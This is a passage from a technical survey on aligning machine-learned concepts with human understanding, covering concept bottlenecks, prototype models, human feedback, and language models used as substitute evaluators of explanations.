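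### Why data alone cannot settle the concepts

Suppose a program draws pictures of an object whose size and hue vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. Now define two new quantities:

u = (size + hue)/√2 and v = (size − hue)/√2.

Like size and hue, u and v vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A program rewritten to start from u and v would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures alone therefore give no reason for a model to learn size and hue rather than u and v, although people have names only for size and hue.

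Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations produce new quantities that have the same distribution but each depend on all the original factors. A method that learns from unlabelled data cannot distinguish these quantities from the original factors, so it cannot guarantee a disentangled result.

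Despite the theorem, a method can still work in practice if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To find out how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels.

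Researchers call concepts identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine them uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as scale. For example, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues proved in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* that sufficiently diverse data lets a learner recover concepts that fit their formal definition, though a person's own concepts may not fit it.

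Labels for the final answer do not solve the problem either. Suppose a model is given two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and must output whether the digits match. If it classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it will get every answer right. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study such reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The shortcuts can occur even when the developer fixes the step from concepts to answer in advance. They derive conditions that would rule out shortcuts and find that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions, even with several remedies added.

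### Labels for factors in the world

The most direct remedy is to train on labels for the concepts themselves. A GlanceNet, the model that Marconato, Passerini and Teso proposed in 2022, combines a concept bottleneck with a variational autoencoder, so it also learns to reconstruct its input. Only some of its internal numbers, the concept scores, affect its answer. The others hold details used to reconstruct the input, which nobody has to interpret.

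Training maximises

quality of the redrawn image + fit to the class labels − β × departure from the expected pattern − γ × error on the concept labels.

Each class is expected to form a cloud of points around its own centre, and the β penalty encourages the numbers to separate the factors. γ sets how much the concept labels count, and only some of the images need them.

*GlanceNets* compared these models with ordinary concept bottlenecks on simple shapes, objects held by a robot arm, and photographs of celebrities, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. Measured by linear DCI, GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually with similar accuracy. On the two artificial datasets, alignment was already very high with 1% of the labels, though for the shapes dataset that is still about 5,900 labelled images. On the celebrity photographs, both kinds of model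 did badly with 1%, even though the researchers kept only ten attributes that ordinary bottlenecks could learn well.

GlanceNets also reject unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them. A model trained on handwritten 4s and 5s might reject a 3 because the numbers representing it lie too far from both class centres, and an 8 because the model cannot redraw the image accurately. The researchers set the thresholds for distance and redrawing error so that the model accepts 95% of the training images.

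To test this, they trained models only on 4s and 5s, then tried to tell from the two concept scores whether other digits were odd or even. They scored leakage from 0% (chance accuracy) to 100% (perfect accuracy). An ordinary bottleneck leaked about 28%, and a GlanceNet about 2%. Without the refusal step, the GlanceNet leaked about 30%, so its better training did not reduce leakage here. In the earlier test with off-centre shapes, a GlanceNet without refusal leaked 98%, compared with 80% for the ordinary bottleneck.

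The leakage figures are low partly because the researchers gave each rejected image a random answer, so a model that rejected every image would have no measured leakage. Refusing unfamiliar inputs is still useful because it stops a reader from relying on concept scores that may have lost their meaning, but it does not reduce the leakage in those scores.

GlanceNets align with factors in the world because the researchers had no access to a person's internal concepts. They assumed that users understand some of the generative factors, and used those as a stand-in. For the simple shapes, "size" means the setting in the program that drew them. The assumption is safe for size, but less so for a celebrity's "big nose", where the label records an annotator's opinion. Marconato and colleagues later named this reliance on world factors as one of the method's two main drawbacks, along with its need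 for annotations. They suggested collecting labels from the user. The training formula could stay the same, but the user would have a lot of labelling to do.

### Labels from foundation models

Many developers now avoid that work by asking a vision-language model to label the images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with the existing annotations in three datasets. They tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which looks for a described object; and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. The table gives each model's precision (the share of its labels that the annotations confirm), followed by its recall (the share of the annotated concepts that it finds).

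| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn 3D shapes | 32%, 30% | 18%, 64% | 13%, 13% |
| Celebrity faces | 58%, 65% | 56%, 54% | 69%, 67% |
| Birds | 53%, 58% | 97%, 90% | 92%, 66% |

The worst results were for plain colours and shapes, which were surely in the training data of all three models. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the pictures was the cause. If so, a label's reliability depends on the kind of image as well as how familiar the concept is, so a developer cannot judge it from the list of concept names.

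Concept models trained on these labels often performed well on their final task even though they had learned the concepts poorly. In the shapes dataset, the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object. A model that learned its concepts from CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on the dataset's own annotations. A second measure tested how well each model's concept scores ranked images that had a concept above images that did not. The CLIP-trained model got only 0.31 on this measure, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on annotations. Random scores should get about 0.5, so values as low as 0.31 are hard to interpret, and the gap between the models is more informative than the figure itself.

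Better labels led to better concepts. On the bird dataset, where Grounding DINO's labels were accurate, the concept model trained on them scored 0.79 for its concepts, compared with 0.91 for the model trained on the dataset's annotations. The other models that used foundation-model labels scored between 0.25 and 0.43. One of them still identified species about as well as the model trained on the annotations, so a developer who checked only the species predictions would have missed the difference in concepts.

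These labelling models were small even by 2025 standards, because Debole and colleagues chose ones that developers could afford to run on whole datasets. Newer models probably label more accurately. The paper also suggests training on the labels in which the vision-language model is confident and asking people to annotate the concepts it handles badly. Someone would first have to check a sample of the labels to find out which concepts those are.

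Labels that disagree with the annotations are also not always wrong. The celebrity dataset includes "young" and "big lips", which have no exact standard. A vision-language model may apply "young" differently from the annotators but in a way many people would accept. Its labels reflect how people used the word in its training data, which is a third convention besides the dataset's and the receiver's.

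### Examples a person can check

When a model learns a concept from labelled images, the receiver cannot tell from the labels what the model learned. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) therefore tie every concept to pictures that the receiver can inspect. Their model cuts an image into parts and compares each part with a limited set of prototypes. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the model assigns each image part the concepts of the prototypes it resembles.

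For example, suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 that an image part matches prototypes A, B and C. If only A and B have the concept "red", then "red" in this model means "matches A or B", so the part is red with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The model rounds this to "yes" before computing its answer, to limit leakage.

Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar image part from the training data, so people see realistic pictures. It also recalculates the numbers for each prototype from its picture, so those numbers contain only information that is in the picture.

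The models were about as accurate as ordinary bottlenecks on birds and coloured digits. On celebrity faces, their concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary bottlenecks. Colamonaco and colleagues also put errors into the training labels for the digits, so that some prototypes had the wrong concept, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Both corrections apply to all future images at once, and ordinary bottlenecks offer no comparable way to repair a concept.

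The table is easiest to check when there are few prototypes, but accuracy improves with more of them. The evidence that people could check it is a set of example tables in which the researchers find the concepts clearly recognisable. Their judgement is plausible for a picture of an 8 labelled "digit 8", but two people might disagree about whether a picture shows a "pointy nose".

A correct table also does not fully determine what a concept means, because a neural network decides which image parts resemble which prototype. *GlanceNets* raised this objection to earlier prototype models, whose concepts could respond to things unrelated to the example shown. If a prototype for "red" shows a red sports car, the receiver can't tell whether a red bus or a grey sports car would count as similar. More prototypes would narrow this down, and cutting out image parts at least rules out the background.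 But Colamonaco and colleagues used whole images for the birds, so a prototype with black wings also shows the beak, the tail and the branch.

### Scoring a model by how quickly people follow it

Labels and prototypes say something about what concepts mean. Response times show how much work a person has to do with a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used them to choose among models that were all accurate enough. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses a preference between models before anyone looks at the data. Here the preference comes from people:

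p(M | X) ∝ p(X | M) · p(M).

The term p(X | M) measures how well model M fits the data X. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average, over a sample of inputs, of

T − t if t ≤ T, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the average time people take to predict the model's output and T is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, an input that takes people 20 seconds contributes 40, and one that takes 70 seconds contributes nothing.

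Every evaluation of the prior requires a small user study, so the search has to be economical. Lage and colleagues first trained 500 decision trees and kept those above an accuracy threshold. After people had worked with some of these trees, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimated the response times for the others, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

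estimated time − uncertainty.

So a tree with an estimate of 24 seconds and an uncertainty of 9 would come before one with an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 2, because the first tree's true time could be much lower.

The participants were machine-learning graduate students and postdocs. Seven worked with trees that predicted people's income from census data, and nine with trees that predicted whether a mushroom was edible. Each search tested ten trees, with eight questions about each. Response times tended to fall as the search went on, but the differences between trees were not statistically significant. Practice probably does not explain the whole trend, because one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

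The search on the mushroom data ended with a tree that had few nodes and short paths, while the search on the census data ended with one that used few features. In simulations, the best tree by one measure could rank far down the list by another. This is a good argument against choosing a single computed measure in advance. However, with so few participants and only one search per dataset, the study does not establish that people need different kinds of tree for the two tasks.

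Online workers' response times varied too much for the method. In a pilot, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds with one tree and 24 others took 30.9 seconds with another, a difference well within the margin of error. Lage and colleagues estimated that one full search with samples of this size would cost about $1,000. They recommended working with the people who will use the model, who would probably be more patient and know the task better.

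The formula gives faster predictions a higher score, whether or not they are right. Accuracy in this study was above 85%, so participants were not simply guessing, but a model that led people to make quick, confident mistakes would also score well. The trees also used given features, such as a person's age, so participants did not have to work out what a learned concept meant. If the formula were applied to a concept model, concepts that are easy to calculate with would score well even if their names were inaccurate.

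### Asking one person what belongs to a concept

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) presents a method for learning concepts directly from the receiver's feedback. It is meant for data such as medical records, which contain hundreds of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. A psychiatrist thinks about whether a patient has anxiety, not about each code. In the model, a concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if at least one code on the list appears in the record.

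The psychiatrist starts each list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety". The program then proposes more codes one at a time, and she accepts or rejects each. She might accept lorazepam, a drug for anxiety, but reject "other insomnia", even if it would make predictions more accurate. Each time she accepts a code, the program refits the weighted sum that turns concepts into a prediction.

To avoid wasting her time, the program first finds the 5% of codes that would most improve accuracy if she accepted them. From these, it proposes the one she is most likely to accept, judging by how often it appears in the same records as codes she has already accepted or rejected. The program uses both criteria because accuracy alone would lead it to keep proposing codes for a different condition that predicts the same outcome, while shared records alone would lead it to miss codes for a separate group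 of patients with the same condition.

The researchers tested the method on psychiatric records, predicting whether patients starting an antidepressant would receive an antipsychotic within a year, and on restaurant reviews, predicting good or bad ratings. In one alternative, the user labelled whole patients or restaurants, and in another, she guided a topic model, which groups words or codes that tend to occur together. The table shows results after ten proposals per concept.

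| | Concept accuracy, psychiatry | Prediction accuracy, psychiatry | Concept accuracy, restaurants | Prediction accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting features | 78% | 61% | 71% | 78% |
| Labelling whole cases | 60% | 58% | 61% | 75% |
| Guiding a topic model | 65% | 61% | 60% | 81% |
| Random forest without concepts | – | 67% | – | 94% |

Asking about features produced the most accurate concepts by a wide margin, but the users were simulated. The researchers had written a list of features for each concept, with a psychiatrist's input in the medical case, and the simulated user accepted any feature on the list. This favoured their method, because the correct concepts had the form that it could learn. A real psychiatrist's idea of anxiety may not be a list of codes.

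She could also approve every item and still end up with a bad concept. Doctors give lorazepam for seizures as well as anxiety, so adding it would classify some patients with epilepsy as anxious. Lage and Doshi-Velez recognise that an acceptable association might make a concept less faithful to what the user means, but leave open how often this happens. Showing her some of the patients each new code would add might help her notice such mistakes.

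In the restaurant results, a model limited to one person's concepts was right 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a model free to use any word. Part of this gap comes from having only a few concepts, so a user willing to define more might narrow it.

### Learning from odd-one-out choices

People can also reveal their concepts without defining or naming them. In an odd-one-out task, they see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the others. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people pick the cake, which implies they find the two animals most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a harder case with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

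*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) showed that a linear transformation trained on people's choices could make a network's similarities more like theirs. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such choices to retrain whole vision models. Their dataset, THINGS, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people but covers only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that large models trained directly on these choices would overfit the pictures and forget much of what they had learned.

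The researchers therefore trained a teacher model first. They took an existing model, left it unchanged, and learned only an adjustment to its output, x′ = Wx + b. The similarity of two pictures, s, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The probability that pictures i and j are the most alike of three is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

If the tapir and sheep have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, the teacher picks the cake with a probability of about 79%. Training moved these probabilities closer to estimates of how people's choices would divide over the same three pictures, so the teacher learned to spread its probabilities more evenly where people disagree. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44% to 62%. The researchers estimated that no model could exceed about 67%, because people do not always agree with each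 other.

The teacher then judged 10 million sets of three pictures, drawn from a collection of more than a million pictures (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, a preprint of the same paper). Each set had two pictures from one broad group, such as animals, and one from another. Other vision models, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

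To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people at three levels of difficulty. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Type of comparison | Students before | Students after | One person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two pictures of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

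The gains were largest for broad categories, where one of the original models was barely better than chance. That model placed lizards close to some plants and fruit with similar colours or textures before retraining, and near other animals afterwards. The retrained models also became less certain about the comparisons that took people longer. They improved at recognising new categories from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, so learning from people did not generally reduce accuracy.

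For broad categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because the models learned the typical answer, and most people sometimes depart from it. The method therefore moves a model towards an average that may fit no one exactly. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may differ between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore the context in which people judge similarity.

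Better similarities do not by themselves produce concepts that people can name. For example, two objects whose size and hue are (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a similarity of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. In terms of the mixed quantities u and v, the objects become (2.12, −0.71) and (2.83, 1.41), and their similarity is still 5. Any rotation of the representation preserves similarities in this way, so a model cannot learn from odd-one-out choices whether to use a number for size or for a blend of size and hue. The choices show which objects belong together, but someone still has to supply labels or names for what distinguishes them.

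### Whose understanding each method captures

These methods differ greatly in the work they ask of people and in whose concepts they end up with.

| Method | What people supply | Whose understanding it captures |
|---|---|---|
| GlanceNets | Concept labels for some of the images | The dataset's convention, or the settings of the program that drew it |
| Foundation-model labels | A list of concept names | The labelling model's use of those names |
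| Prototypes | Concept labels, then checks of a table | The dataset's convention, until someone edits the table |
| Response times | Eight predictions per model from each of seven to nine people | The average speed of a small group |
| Accepting or rejecting features | One starting feature and ten yes-or-no answers per concept | One receiver |
| Odd-one-out choices | 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people | The average of a crowd |

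The input that takes the least effort per concept is also the most personal, but it came from simulated users. The method with by far the most human data does not model any particular person, and would be difficult to personalise in its present form. The people in THINGS made about 380 choices each on average, while the adjustment W in the teacher has more than 1.3 million entries. One person's choices could therefore at most fine-tune a W already learned from many people's choices.

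It therefore seems more practical to start from a shared convention and correct it for one receiver than to learn that person's concepts from scratch. With images, for example, a radiologist could look through a table of prototypes learned from general labels and change only the entries she disagrees with. Her effort would depend on the number of prototypes, not images, but she would still have to trust the network's measure of which images resemble each prototype.

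The value of such corrections depends on how much receivers differ, which none of these studies measured. To test this, two psychiatrists could each build a model by accepting and rejecting codes, then try to predict both models' outputs for new patients. If each predicted their own model better, it would have captured something specific to that psychiatrist, but if both predicted the two models equally well, one set of concepts could serve the whole profession.

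## Language models as substitutes for human evaluators

Comparing two psychiatrists' models would take hours of their time, and a researcher comparing many explanation methods on many datasets could need hundreds of participants. Some researchers therefore give the participant's task to a language model, which can answer thousands of questions for a few dollars. The language model's own abilities and habits affect its answers. In the cognitive models of explanation described earlier, researchers specify what the simulated person expects, notices and forgets, but they don't do this for a language model. They can only find out whether it responds to explanations as people do by comparing its answers with people's answers.

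### Predicting a classifier from its concepts

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models for forward simulation with concept explanations. They wanted to explain text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. A second model, the simulator, had to predict the classifier's answers in a test with three phases:

1. The simulator receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
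2. In most versions, it then receives 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts. There are no explanations in this phase, because they would give the answers away.

A concept in these explanations is a direction in the classifier's internal numbers. The simulator typically receives each concept as the five words that activate it most strongly, with plus or minus signs to show how far the concept counts for or against a class. The score is the share of new answers that the simulator predicts correctly. Poché and colleagues chose the 40 texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them wrongly. Without this balance, a simulator would get a high score by labelling the texts correctly itself.

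The researchers compared five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines, one that treated each internal number as a concept and one that gave no explanation. Running 24,560 versions of the test on GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so they counted how often each method beat each of the others under the same conditions.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes the classifier's internal numbers by adding parts and never subtracting them, came first overall and on each of the four datasets. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which pack as much information as possible into a few components, ranked below giving no explanation. NMF also came first when two Gemini models acted as simulators. Poché and colleagues suggest that concepts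 work better when they take only positive values and only a few are active at once.

The methods differed mainly when the researchers hid the class names. With real names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, and the researchers suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself. When they replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. The researchers acknowledged that they had no proof people would rank the methods in the same order.

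### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

Two of the ConSim researchers revisited this suspicion with new colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026). They repeated the test with four other simulators and six datasets, and broadly recovered the original ranking. But simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's answers.

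This result is surprising because of the balance between right and wrong answers. Suppose the classifier labelled 10 of the 20 new texts correctly and the other 10 wrongly.

| What the simulator does | Correct answers matched | Errors matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Matches every correct answer and four errors | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.7 |
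| Misses one correct answer and matches five errors | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.7 |

The score is the average of the simulator's matching rates on the classifier's correct answers and on its errors. Since the rate for correct answers can't exceed 100%, a score of 0.7 requires the simulator to match at least 40% of the errors. A simulator with no information about the classifier can do this only if it tends to make the same mistakes. That could easily happen with ambiguous texts. For example, if a surgeon's biography mostly describes hospital appointments, both models might answer "physician". A high score is therefore no evidence that the simulator has learned anything about the classifier.

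On film reviews, by contrast, every simulator given only the task description gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews but matched the classifier's answer only about half the time. The true labels remained the best predictor of the simulators' answers even when the prompt included explanations.

Concept explanations generally raised prediction accuracy by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. Highlighting important words or adding written reasons helped even less. The fourth and weakest simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when it would disagree, generally lowered its accuracy.

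The content of the concepts also seemed to matter little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". SVD's main concept included "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on these three occupations. The SVD concept could describe the classifier accurately even though it looks unhelpful, since a classifier may have learned odd associations. The test could not show which description better predicts the classifier's errors, as a useful test would.

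Poché, Jourdan and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification task directly, but do not claim that the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. People who expect a classifier to agree with them similarly solve the task themselves.

### How explanations reveal hidden names

Hiding the class names was supposed to prevent this shortcut, but it created another. Suppose a simulator is given only the labels Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2 for the three occupations. An explanation that links Class_0 with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" reveals that Class_0 means "dentist". The simulator can then classify the new biographies itself, as it did before.

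Poché, Jourdan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately uninformative method that uses the class names as concepts, so it explains the answer "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". Its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002 when the real class names were used. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method, the sparse autoencoder. Removing the class names from the explanations would not be enough, because a word like "teeth" would still identify the dentists.

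This affects the original ranking, because only the tests with hidden names separated the methods. The ranking may partly reflect how clearly each method's words give away the classes. It could still be right, since a classifier may well rely on words typical of a class. But the test cannot show whether an explanation describes the classifier or only helps the evaluator identify the labels.

The researchers recommend adding this uninformative method to any test with hidden names, so that a real method has to beat it. They also recommend using several simulators, favouring the more capable ones, and reporting results for each. Researchers should repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, report the size of any gain as well as its statistical significance, and choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't already solve.

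Finally, they recommend including more of the classifier's errors. If 80% of the texts are errors, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.2. But in a two-class task, a simulator could then score 0.8 by always giving the wrong label, so the recommendation works better with three or more classes.

The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations. Being better at the task will not be enough by itself, because the simulators were nearly perfect at judging film reviews and still failed to predict the classifier's outputs.

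### Whether models and people rank explanations alike

ConSim did not establish whether people would produce the same ranking. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this more generally by giving 14 models adapted versions of five published experiments on explanations. It compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

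The average correlation was 0.65. It was highest (0.76) for how explanations of a film recommendation affected people's intention to watch the film, and lowest (0.51) for people's willingness to follow advice on how to get a loan. Individual models averaged between 0.31 and 0.88 across the five experiments.

These figures are less precise than they look, because three of the experiments compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, of which one gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1, so a random order has an even chance of reaching 0.5 or more. The overall pattern is unlikely to be luck, since at least 12 of the 14 models had a positive correlation in each of these experiments. But the models learned from similar data, so they aren't 14 independent tests.

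Kenny and colleagues explain why a ranking can survive even when the models' scores are wrong. Two inaccurate thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. In the same way, a model is certain to preserve the order of explanations i and j if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|,

where μ is people's average score with an explanation and ε is the model's average score minus that of people. In one of the experiments, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They scored 63.6% with explanations of what would have changed the answer and 59.0% without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. If a model scored 20 points higher than people in the first condition and 17 points higher in the second, the order would stay the same. If it scored 14 and 20 points higher, the order would reverse, to 77.6% against 79.0%. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest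 to reproduce, and these are often what researchers want to measure.

The approach also fails when a language model can do the task unaided. In one experiment, people classified biographies by occupation with an AI's help. The language models were already so accurate at this task that explanations could hardly improve their answers, and the researchers left it out of the main average. The biographies came from the same collection that ConSim used.

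None of the five experiments involved learned concepts, so the results give only indirect support for using simulators to test such concepts. The models also did not always do the same task as people. Because the models had probably encountered the formula for blood alcohol during training, Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about features called x1, x2 and so on. They recommend using simulators to select promising explanations before testing them on people.

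### Panels of model judges

A language model can also rate an explanation without predicting anything from it. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of five small models to rate the explanations of concept bottleneck models. Each judge receives an image, its true class, the bottleneck's prediction and up to five of the concepts that contributed most to that prediction. Each judge scores the explanation from 1 to 9, and the benchmark converts the sum of the five scores to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which becomes (33 − 5)/40 = 0.7.

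To check the panel, the researchers first collected 2,700 judgements from people, mostly students. In each of 900 comparisons, three people saw two bottlenecks' explanations for the same image and chose the more useful one or called them equal. All three agreed in only 31% of comparisons, and 12% had no majority.

| Comparisons included | Panel's agreement with people | Agreement expected by chance |
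|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| People preferred one or called a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| All three people preferred the same one | 83.3% | 50% |

The panel did better than its best single member when people had a preference (70.7% against 63.3%), but not when ties were included (56.9% against 57.5%). Part of its advantage probably comes from summing scores, because two sums between 5 and 45 are less likely to be equal than two scores between 1 and 9, and equal scores count as a miss whenever people had a preference. Karadag and colleagues also chose the panel's scale and method of combining scores by comparing several options on these same human judgements, so 70.7% is probably slightly optimistic. The other two scales they tried still reached 67.3%.

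Each explanation was scored separately because the language-model judges were unreliable when comparing two at once. Swapping the order of the explanations changed a judge's preference in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

The resulting rankings differed considerably from rankings by accuracy. On a set of everyday images, the most accurate of five bottlenecks had the lowest explanation score. The panel was therefore measuring something other than accuracy, but something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because the judges couldn't see how each concept score was calculated. If a leaky "tail" concept actually detected cats, the panel could still give "cat, because of the tail" a high score, and so could the students. Karadag and colleagues accept that their rankings don't prove that any explanation is faithful.

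### Descriptions of features, scored by another model

Language models write most of the descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders find in other language models, because there are often far too many features for people to inspect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a typical procedure. A model receives passages that activate a feature, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description of the feature. In a second request, a model receives the description and 14 new, unmarked passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Ten of these passages are random, and the other four are drawn from those that activate the feature.

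Because most features are rarely active, the score needs a baseline. If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a model that always answered "no" would be right 10 times out of 14, or 71%.

Researchers call this kind of test detection. In simulation, an older test, the evaluator predicts how strongly the feature activates at each word. In "fuzzing", the evaluator judges whether the right words are marked in a passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the tests can disagree. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is "the word bank". The description identifies the right word in a passage about rivers, so it does well at fuzzing. But it does badly at detection, because it also fits passages about money.

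The scores also depend heavily on details that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. For simulation scores on a small language model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid the problem. For three of the four tests they studied, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

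Unstable scores limit how well a model can agree with people. According to a standard result in measurement theory, if random errors are independent, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. Reliability here is the share of variation that reflects stable differences between features. For detection on the small model, it was 0.18 across random samples. A score from one sample could therefore have a correlation of at most √0.18, or about 0.42, with judgements people made from other passages.

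Using more passages for each feature should help. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each feature at least 50 times without using a description. In each test, the evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't belong. *From Input to Output* (2026) asked two people to rate how plausible the descriptions were, without showing them the system's scores. The table compares these results with those of two studies in which people predicted activations from descriptions.

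| Study | What people judged | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Odd passage out, 56 features | Correlation of 0.84 |
| *C²R* | Predicted activations, 30 features | 97.3% of predictions; correlation of 0.74 between scores |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Predicted activations in 14 images, two features | Correlation of 0.62 |
| *From Input to Output* | Plausibility of descriptions, 40 features | Same pass-or-fail verdict on 38 features for one person and 37 for the other |

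The highest correlation comes from the test without descriptions. It shows that the model and the people found the same features coherent, but not that a description would convey the pattern they recognized. The people were the researchers themselves, who knew far more about such features than most users would. They chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and mostly did better than the model.

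The 97.3% agreement is less impressive if a feature is inactive in most passages, because two raters who usually answer "no" will usually agree. The correlation of 0.74 is more informative. For the image features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the model predicted activations for two features better than people did, a difference that a correlation between model and human scores can hide. Although the model received only written captions of image sections, not the images, the predictions it made from its own descriptions correlated with the true activations at 0.66 for "branches" and 0.88 for "water", compared with people's averages of 0.51 and 0.63. A researcher who used the model's scores to estimate how well people could predict these features would have overestimated their performance on both.

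### A capable reader and a particular one

If a simulator predicts a model better with an explanation than without it, and has no shortcut, the explanation must contain information about the model that a capable reader can use. It makes sense to check this before recruiting participants. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, the result is harder to interpret, because the simulator may have failed to use helpful information, as may have happened with the film reviews.

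Even a clear success with a simulator may not carry over to people. In ConSim, the simulator had 20 examples and all the important concepts in its prompt while it answered. A person would have to remember them or keep looking back. In experiments by Rawshan and colleagues, people found decision rules harder to recall than to read. A person in a hurry might also read only the first few concepts.

Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated runs of one simulator show how much a model's answers vary, but not whether this variation matches the differences between people in expertise or attention. A language model can use the word "intraepithelial" correctly every time, so an explanation that depends on the word could pass a test with a simulator even if a patient wouldn't understand it. A researcher could ask the model to answer as a patient would, but would need some patients to check those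 answers.

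## Teaching people concepts they do not yet have

A patient who doesn't know the word "intraepithelial" can learn it by asking a doctor. But most of the methods described so far treat the receiver's vocabulary as fixed and look for machine concepts that match it. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who developed TCAV, and several colleagues argue that this will not be enough, because capable models may use concepts that nobody has a word for, and people can understand these only by learning something new.

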